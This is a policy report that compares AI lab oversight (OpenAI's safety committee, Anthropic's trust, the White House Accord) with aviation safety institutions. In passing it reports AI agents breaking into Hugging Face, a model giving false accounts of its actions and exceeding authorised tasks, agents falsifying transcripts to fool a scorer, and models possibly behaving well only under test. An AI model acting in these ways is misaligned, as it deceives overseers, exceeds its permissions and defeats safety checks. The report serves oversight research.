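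In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated models for the US government. If nobody has left, the committee now has five members. Three of them are technical on a broad definition, since Kolter and Christiano are AI specialists and D'Angelo was once Facebook's chief technology officer. That is a much larger share than Boeing's board had in 2019.

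The committee's powers rest partly on an agreement from October 2025, in which the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure its business in return for 20 concessions. One concession allows the committee to require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. Another requires directors, when deciding questions of safety and security, to disregard shareholders' profits and consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

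Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, compared these promises with the public record and found one encouraging piece of evidence, Kolter's testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee can affect a release, though the public doesn't know which models were delayed or why.

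The campaign also found several weaknesses in the committee. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff. OpenAI promised in 2024 to brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, but it hasn't said how managers inform the committee of incidents. It also hasn't published the contract behind the committee's right to approve decisions, or explained which decisions count as matters of safety and security. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee could stop a training run.

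Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Until Christiano joined, Kolter was the only one who did not. The states required a second such director by late October 2026, and Christiano seems to qualify because he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

### Anthropic's committee and its trust

Anthropic divides oversight between a committee of its board and a separate trust. The company described both in the share registration document it published in October 2026. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan is a doctor, and Liddell trained as an engineer but made his career in finance and government.

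Neither is an AI specialist. Narasimhan has experience proving to a regulator that a product is safe before selling it, which is useful to a company that has never had to do so. But Boeing's board also had directors from drug and medical device companies, and their experience didn't lead them to question MCAS.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of the company's directors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined on 21 October. Stubbs can judge experimental evidence, but none of the four has made a career in AI. Weinberg, a technology journalist, reports that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars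 a year and receive no shares. Trustees often attend board meetings.

The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* To stop a release against management's wishes, it would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them with people who would. That could take too long if the release were a week away. The trust also receives regular safety briefings and can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, according to the blog post *The Filing*.

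Anthropic's seven co-founders hold another share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document by the commentator thezvi, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This seems fair, since few of the trustees could examine a safety test. They were probably chosen to protect the company's purpose over many years.

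Anthropic's board also has a looser legal duty than OpenAI's. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Its directors could lawfully delay a model for safety reasons, and the company warns investors that it might give up opportunities. OpenAI's directors must not consider shareholders' profits in that decision.

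### Google, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about the other large American developers. Google DeepMind's safety councils consist of its own staff, so they are part of management. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes with less than 15 percent of the shares, according to Weinberg. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it listed on the stock market in June 2026. A safety committee at either company would have trouble blocking a model that the controlling shareholder was determined to release.

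| Body | Members | Technical members | Information it receives | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Christiano, if nobody has left | Two AI specialists; three on a broad definition | Briefings on safety tests for major releases; duties to report incidents unclear | Can delay or halt it |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Narasimhan and Liddell | No AI specialist; Liddell has an engineering degree | Unclear from public accounts | No separate power described in public accounts |
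| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Include Shah, Bernanke, Fontaine and Stubbs | One physicist among these four | Reportedly, regular safety briefings | Indirect, by electing and removing directors |
| Bodies at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | Staff councils at Google DeepMind; little public information on the others | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

A board's formal power can also be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable shares. Two of the directors who had fired him resigned. Delaying one model threatens far less money than removing a chief executive, so a committee with a smaller power that it can use often is more likely to get its way.

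### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them too
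- an independent committee of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find

The accord is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the approach as corporate self-policing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, though they plan to meet regularly to set standards.

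The best part of the accord is its reporting arrangement. Under it, directors should hear about safety from the people who run and check the controls, so an auditor who finds a problem would not have to rely on the chief executive to pass it on. Boeing's directors heard about safety when the chief executive chose to tell them.

The accord is vaguer about the committee's membership and powers. Its passage on the committee, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, doesn't require any member to understand AI and doesn't mention stopping a release or a training run. Directors can hardly ensure that a company fixes a dangerous model if they have no power to hold the model back, so they should ask for that power in writing. They may not get it at a company where one shareholder has most of the votes. The signatories accept that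 turning the accord's steps into law may make sense.

### Who decided to pause OpenAI's training?

OpenAI faced several hard safety decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026. They should be a good test of its committee, but public accounts don't make clear what the committee did in most of them.

| Decision in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the committee did |
|---|---|---|
| Response to warnings before the Hugging Face breach, May to July | Let testing continue | Unknown, including whether anyone told it |
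| Inquiry into the breach | Investigated, with some outside help | Oversaw the inquiry, according to OpenAI |
| August pause, as the model GPT-6 Astra approached "critical" ability in cyberattacks | Paused some training and evaluation, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August | Unclear |
| September pause, after further security problems | Temporarily halted training of some of its most advanced models | Unclear |
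| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Dropped a release planned for October | Unclear |

The last decision is the best documented. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond authorised tasks without checking first. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes an explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, but doesn't mention the board or its committee. Neither does Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

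OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers the pauses and the shelved model. It says that the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff, "may" review decisions about risk and that the committee may oversee them. That leaves open whether either body did so in these cases. The committee might have ordered the model's withdrawal, advised managers to withdraw it or heard about it afterwards.

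OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual conference for software developers, where it has often presented new products. Its managers gave up a valuable launch, which suggests that they took the test results seriously. But the public can't tell from this whether the committee would have stopped the release if managers had wanted to go ahead. If managers impose a pause, they can also lift it when commercial pressure grows, whereas a committee could first insist on evidence that the problem has been fixed.

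The committee also lacks a stable standard to apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI had intended to add safeguards for "critical" models before any model reached that level, but according to Not For Private Gain, it classed GPT-6 Astra as critical in cybersecurity without having added them.

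In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. The campaign calls it weaker because it leaves out the promise to stop developing a model with critical abilities and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released. Yet this is the document that can expose OpenAI to penalties under California's law. FAA engineers can cite published rules when they refuse a certificate, but the committee would be relying on promises that OpenAI has been rewriting.

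A lawsuit by California may soon make more of the record public. In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He also blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested these allegations yet. But a lawsuit gave Boeing's shareholders a chance to show what the directors had known, and this one could give California a chance to show what OpenAI's committee knew.

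### What can an AI specialist on the committee see?

When a report says that a model "didn't quite meet the bar", a specialist can ask questions that a director without technical training might not think to ask, such as how many times the staff ran each test, whether the model seemed to know it was being tested, and whether anyone checked its account of its own actions against the computer's logs. The last question would be essential for GPT-6.1 Astra, which was sometimes untruthful about what it had done. Kolter's testimony suggests that such questions matter in practice, because some of the delays came simply from the committee asking for more data.

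Specialists may also recognise a safety decision that looks like ordinary engineering. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by three former employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions that the reasoning of models like GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor. Not For Private Gain repeats a rumour that this was partly due to a technique that made Astra smarter and cheaper to run. If that is true, the choice to use it resembles Boeing's decision to let MCAS rely on one sensor. Engineers would have chosen the technique long before the release, and a director who didn't understand monitoring would have had little reason to ask about it.

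The main argument against specialists is that they may think like the people they oversee. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, partly while he was at OpenAI. He may therefore find it harder than an outsider to doubt the company's basic approach. The foundation replies that he has been an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and says it wants people who will challenge prevailing assumptions.

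His career also shows how small the field is. In 2023 he was a trustee of Anthropic's trust, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. He founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and METR is now one of OpenAI's outside evaluators. He also advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but to avoid a conflict with his role on OpenAI's committee, he will take no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in any evaluation of a model. The government therefore loses his expertise for some of its most important work.

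A committee made up entirely of people like Christiano could miss whatever the whole field has missed, though none of this means that he will be lenient. An engineer from aviation or nuclear power would know less about AI models but might be quicker to notice that staff had grown used to an alarm.

Financial conflicts are a separate problem that affects directors of every background. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company is worth nearly $200 billion, so the charity gets richer when OpenAI does well. Its two other recent directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by giving its trustees no shares. But its board uses an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles director nominations.

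### How could bad news reach the committee?

Even an excellent specialist on the board can't ask about a safety concern that nobody has reported. Companies could let safety staff take concerns straight to the directors without a manager's permission. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to OpenAI's committee in October 2026, after OpenAI had fired them. All three had worked on safety, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. They write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak.

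The former employees' accounts give only one side of the dispute about why they lost their jobs. Even so, staff will hesitate to use a direct line to the committee if they believe they could be fired for it. The committee could reassure them by insisting on reviewing any dismissal of a safety employee before it takes effect. It would then hear the employee's account while it could still intervene. Managers could still dismiss people for misconduct, but they would have to explain their reasons.

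A direct line would probably not have been enough before the Hugging Face breach. The staff who dealt with the June alert saw no need to stop the test, so they had no reason to use it. A fixed reporting rule, like the one Boeing now has for serious events, would have worked better. An AI company could require a report whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission or evades a control, whether or not managers are worried. Under that rule, OpenAI's committee would have heard about the problem in May.

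An internal audit team could find problems that nobody had noticed. OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the breach. An auditor could have discovered this through the routine work of listing every test in progress and checking which ones had monitoring. The accord's second layer is a team of this kind, but the companies didn't say who would control its budget or appoint its head. The committee should do both, because a team that depends on the chief executive for these things has a reason to go easy on the company.

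Outside members would be most useful for judging what the audits and reports find. They need some staff of their own, because a few part-time directors could not examine 80 incidents. OpenAI has also agreed to give four organisations, including METR, what it calls deep access to its models and systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes and for cooling-off periods. OpenAI could send the assessors' findings to its managers and the committee at the same time, so that directors see them before anyone can soften them.

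## Did aviation become safe for reasons that AI lacks?

Safety committees, outside audits and near-miss reports may help AI less than they helped aviation, because aviation had other advantages too. Rival airlines all needed the public to trust flying. The industry survived its accidents and learned from them, engineers understood the machines fairly well, and governments accepted common standards. If those advantages explain most of aviation's safety record, AI companies could copy its institutions and still get much worse results.

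### Does one company's accident hurt its rivals?

A crash can frighten people away from flying altogether, so every airline may lose customers when one has an accident. That gives rivals a reason to cooperate on safety. *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a 2020 report by Will Hunt published at Berkeley, examined whether competition was nevertheless pushing aviation companies to adopt AI carelessly. Hunt interviewed people in the industry and studied how it used automation.

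Gupta (2020) reports in *Research summary* that Hunt found little evidence of competition overriding safety. Companies used AI for jobs like planning routes and predicting when parts would need maintenance, but didn't let it fly the aircraft. They voluntarily paid for testing and were open about their mistakes. The industry also discouraged companies from competing over safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus retracted it.

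This is encouraging, but shared interest may not explain all of it. Companies were also waiting for standards before selling AI for more critical jobs, and a manufacturer gains little by rushing a product it can't get certified. Boeing's hurry to match Airbus with the 737 MAX shows that rivalry can damage safety even in aviation. Boeing alone then bore much of the cost of the crashes, through fines and lost contracts.

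AI developers have less reason than airlines to worry about each other's accidents. A plane crash harms the airline's own customers, whereas an AI system may harm someone who never used it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people using ChatGPT had little reason to fear for themselves. Worried customers can also switch to another developer in minutes, so one company's accident might bring business to its rivals.

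The incidents of 2026 hurt some developers more than others. California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, but the political damage reached other developers too. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three states' frontier AI laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" and wrote about AI labs in general.

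Many employees also seem to think they share a problem. On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, found the agreement striking in an industry with "bitter rivalries" (Fortune, 2026). But the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet, so signing required little of their employers.

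The threat of regulation gives AI developers a shared interest, but a somewhat different one from that of airlines. Companies that fear new rules can work together to prevent accidents, but they can also lobby together or hide accidents.

Airlines had no national system for warning each other about near misses until the government set one up after the 1974 TWA crash, so AI developers' weak cooperation in 2026 is a poor reason to think they can never do better. Governments could also strengthen each developer's own interest in safety by making it pay for the damage its systems do to outsiders.

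### Can people learn from an AI catastrophe?

Aviation learned from fatal accidents. Higgins writes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began. But no crash prevented the industry from learning from it. Even after the deadliest, which killed 583 people at Tenerife in 1977, investigators could find the causes and airlines could change how their crews worked.

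Some AI accidents might leave nobody able to do that. A system could permanently escape human control, or help someone spread a deadly disease around the world. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that dozens of leading AI scientists have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The scientists' statement is good evidence that experts worry about extinction, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

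Even if unsurvivable accidents are rare, trial and error is a bad way to find their causes. Suppose a technology has 100 hidden faults that are equally likely to cause the next accident, and engineers find and fix each fault only after it causes one. If one of those 100 accidents is unsurvivable, the chance that it happens is 10 percent within the first ten accidents, 50 percent within the first 50, and 100 percent by the last.

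Less dramatic accidents can also be irreversible. A developer whose model weights are stolen can't be sure of recovering every copy. Trager and colleagues point out that running a model takes much less computing power than creating one, so far more people could use a stolen model than could have built it.

Another worry is that every copy of an AI model has the same faults, and a trigger such as a jailbreak that spreads online can reach all the copies at once. Aircraft of the same type share faults too. Every 737 MAX had MCAS, but it took a false sensor reading to activate the software wrongly, and sensors on different aircraft usually fail at different times. The two MAX crashes came more than four months apart, which gave regulators time to act.

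An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously on any given day:

| | If the copies fail independently | If the copies always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| What happens on most days | Up to two copies fail | Nothing |
| Average wait for the first failure | About a day and a half | 1,000 days |
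| Copies that fail on that day | Usually one or two | All 1,000 |

The average number of failures is the same whether the copies fail independently or together, but the company can learn from independent failures while they are still small. If the copies fail together, the company will typically see no failures for a couple of years, and perhaps much longer, before all the copies fail at once.

Real models fall between these extremes, because their copies work on different tasks and can respond differently to similar situations. More than half, but not all, of the OpenAI agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Still, the agents made the problem worse by passing ideas to each other, which faulty aircraft sensors can't do.

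Identical copies also make repairs easier. Airlines had to modify each 737 MAX separately, but a developer can change every hosted copy of a model at almost the same time. Engineers can study one copy and apply what they learn to the rest.

People can also learn from AI incidents that fall short of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage, and developers can use what outside researchers learned about why the agents did it to design better tests and sandboxes before agents can do something worse. Aviation safety experts similarly turned to studying near misses as crashes became rarer.

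This is a good reply for any failure that shows up in a mild form first, but a much weaker one for failures that don't. A model might behave well until it has enough ability or access to do serious harm, in which case its earlier record would be misleading. People also have to act on the warnings they get, which the FAA didn't do before the Washington collision and OpenAI didn't do before the Hugging Face breach.

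Aviation engineers work out in advance how an aircraft could fail and design against it, rather than relying on crashes to find the worst failures. AI needs the same approach to accidents that nobody could survive, but engineers must understand a system quite well to predict how it will fail.

They also need a safe way to stop it. In autumn 2026 the FAA ordered the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001, after bad data disrupted its radar and radio links. More than 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely over the next four hours, according to the newsletter Regroup Playbook. Controllers had practised procedures for sacrificing efficiency to keep people safe.

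A hospital or power company that relies on an AI model needs a fallback of this kind. Without one, a government might hesitate to suspend a dangerous model because doing so would cause a different disaster. A one-day trial without AI systems would be a cheap way to find out whether critical services can manage without them.

### Do engineers understand the machine?

Researchers call airlines and nuclear power stations high-reliability organisations because they do dangerous work with very few accidents. Their staff use checklists, rehearse emergencies and treat small faults as warnings. Sceptics doubt that these practices would work at AI companies. A pilot's checklist works because engineers know what happens if the flaps are in the wrong position, and crews can practise handling the failure in a simulator. Nobody has a list of checks that would make a new AI model safe, so a company might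 follow a checklist that does little and believe it is safer than it is.

Staff may then get used to ignoring burdensome rules that don't fit their work. In her study of the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used "normalisation of deviance" to describe how people come to accept warning signs when nothing terrible follows. Shuttles had returned safely with damaged O-rings before Challenger, which made the damage seem acceptable. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in June 2026, when staff let a test continue after a security alert.

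AI developers often can't predict what a model will do, and they replace it within months, so they have little time to learn how it behaves. Airlines, by contrast, have flown versions of the 737 since the 1960s. Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist who chairs the science and security board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes AI as "a technology we do not understand", the Arms Control Association reports. That goes a bit too far, since developers know how they built and trained their models.

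An aircraft also behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may not. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts, though mostly to fool the automated scorer, and GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests could make people more confident without making them safer. This is probably the biggest difference between the two technologies, and aviation's usual ways of testing a design don't address it.

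The rest of the sceptics' case is less decisive. Early aviation was poorly understood too. Two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight in 1954 because engineers had underestimated metal fatigue. Engineers came to understand aircraft better partly because investigators and regulators kept learning from such failures. AI developers can also learn from failures that people survive.

Aviation also keeps poorly understood technology out of jobs where its mistakes would be dangerous. Hunt saw companies doing this in 2020, and the FAA and EASA have since begun with small neural networks whose mistakes would do little harm. Developers of general-purpose models often do the reverse by releasing a model to millions of people and letting customers find uses for it, although the technology doesn't require this. Governments could require close human supervision wherever a model's mistakes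 could kill someone, and relax it as evidence of safety builds up.

Some of aviation's methods, such as tamper-proof recorders, even help against deception, because people can be deceptive too. But a second copy of a model is a less reliable check than a second pilot, because both copies have had the same training and may overlook, or go along with, the same bad idea.

Methods that help people work together transfer most easily. Before the Tenerife collision, a flight engineer asked whether another aircraft was clear of the runway, but the captain dismissed his doubt and continued the take-off. Airlines later adopted crew resource management, which trains junior crew to challenge the captain and captains to listen. An AI researcher who wants to stop a test needs the same confidence to speak up, and can do so without fully understanding the model.

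The comparison with aviation can be useful even where it fails. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She argues that discovering why a successful nuclear policy wouldn't suit AI is an important lesson in itself. Engineers can't trace a neural network's weights back to written requirements, as they do with the code in aircraft software, so an AI regulator knows from the start that it will need another kind of evidence.

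### Would other countries trust an AI certificate?

An aircraft can fly between countries because their governments accept common standards. Delegates from more than 50 nations met in Chicago in late 1944 to agree on them. Regroup Playbook recounts that the United States wanted freedom for its airlines, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The delegates largely left that dispute to be settled in later deals between pairs of countries, but they agreed on technical matters such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

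Their treaty created ICAO, whose standards now fill 19 annexes. National regulators put the standards into law and enforce them. ICAO audits how well each country does this and publishes the results. If the auditors find a serious weakness in how a country oversees its airlines, airports or aircraft, they can declare a "significant safety concern".

ICAO can't punish a country that fails an audit, but other countries can refuse to accept its certificates. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's certificates without repeating all the work behind them. Trager and colleagues explain that Chinese law recognises foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's.

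The FAA also rates foreign regulators. It places a country in Category 1 if its regulator meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it doesn't, and it can keep airlines from a Category 2 country out of the American market. An airline that wants American passengers so has good reason to press its own government for better regulation. Governments can also act in individual cases, as Britain did in 2015 when it stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner crashed shortly into its flight from there.

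The system took a long time to build and still has gaps. The FAA began its ratings in 1992 and ICAO began compulsory audits in 1999, about half a century after the Chicago conference. CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'* (2026) reports that ICAO calls countries' enforcement of those rules "inconsistent". In CAPA's *ICAO director of legal affairs* (2026), ICAO's Michal Gill says disputes over closed airspace and the shooting down of aircraft distract the organization's governing bodies from setting standards.

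AI has no similar arrangement, and a government would find it harder to keep out a foreign model than a foreign airline, because an aircraft has to land while a model can be used over the internet or its weights downloaded. A country that doesn't trust an American approval of a model can do its own tests, but few countries have the staff or access to do them well.

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify the countries that enforced them, rather than individual companies. Members would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start the scheme and let others join.

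They leave the exact standards open but sketch one version, in which each country would license three things:

- the development and release of models above a threshold, for example 10<sup>24</sup> operations of training, a tenth of the figure in the EU's AI Act
- companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips

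National regulators would inspect the companies, so developers would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors would steal their secrets.

A government that punishes another country usually hurts itself too, so it has a reason to wait for someone else to act. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the import ban a condition of certification. A country that failed to enforce the ban could then lose its own access to other markets.

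But the ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether engineers designed it with an uncertified model, and Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Most governments would also struggle to enforce it against the United States or China, because their own companies want American and Chinese AI. The FAA's ratings work partly because foreign airlines need the American market more than the United States needs any one of them. The EU might have enough buying power to make a similar threat, but a small country acting alone would not.

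Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a major market left the scheme, other members might follow. Countries without advanced AI industries may also distrust a scheme created by the leading AI countries. Hatz describes a nuclear precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international organisation control of dangerous nuclear activities. According to one account in her review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

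Political support for an international body grew in 2026. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 21 September 2026), Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, warned of serious risks to safety and security. They urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when AI systems reached certain levels of ability. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

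Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 leaders who endorsed the call at its launch, none of them from the United States or China. The call isn't binding and doesn't specify which AI abilities would trigger a meeting. Without the two countries that lead AI development, the new oversight body could help other countries share tests and incident reports, but it would have little control over the most capable models.

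Supporters also disagree about what to copy. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO Amodei seeks tougher AI rules* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared AI with aviation but called for closer coordination among democracies. Such coordination would be easier to negotiate than a universal agreement, but it would leave out China.

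Regroup Playbook prefers the ICAO model because nuclear inspectors track scarce physical materials, whereas anyone can copy software. This is mostly right, but the advanced chips used to train large models are physical and fairly scarce. Trager and colleagues suggest the organisation they propose could track these chips much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material. An AI body could therefore audit national regulators, as ICAO does, and also inspect the largest data centres.

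Regroup Playbook also proposes to follow the Chicago delegates by keeping safety standards separate from arguments over export controls and access to computing power. That might make it easier for the United States and China to agree on technical matters, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities or what counts as an incident. But Trager and colleagues rely on trade restrictions to make countries obey the standards. Governments could wait decades after agreeing on aviation's rules to add much of that pressure, but they would probably need it much sooner for AI, while the United States and China were still competing over chips.
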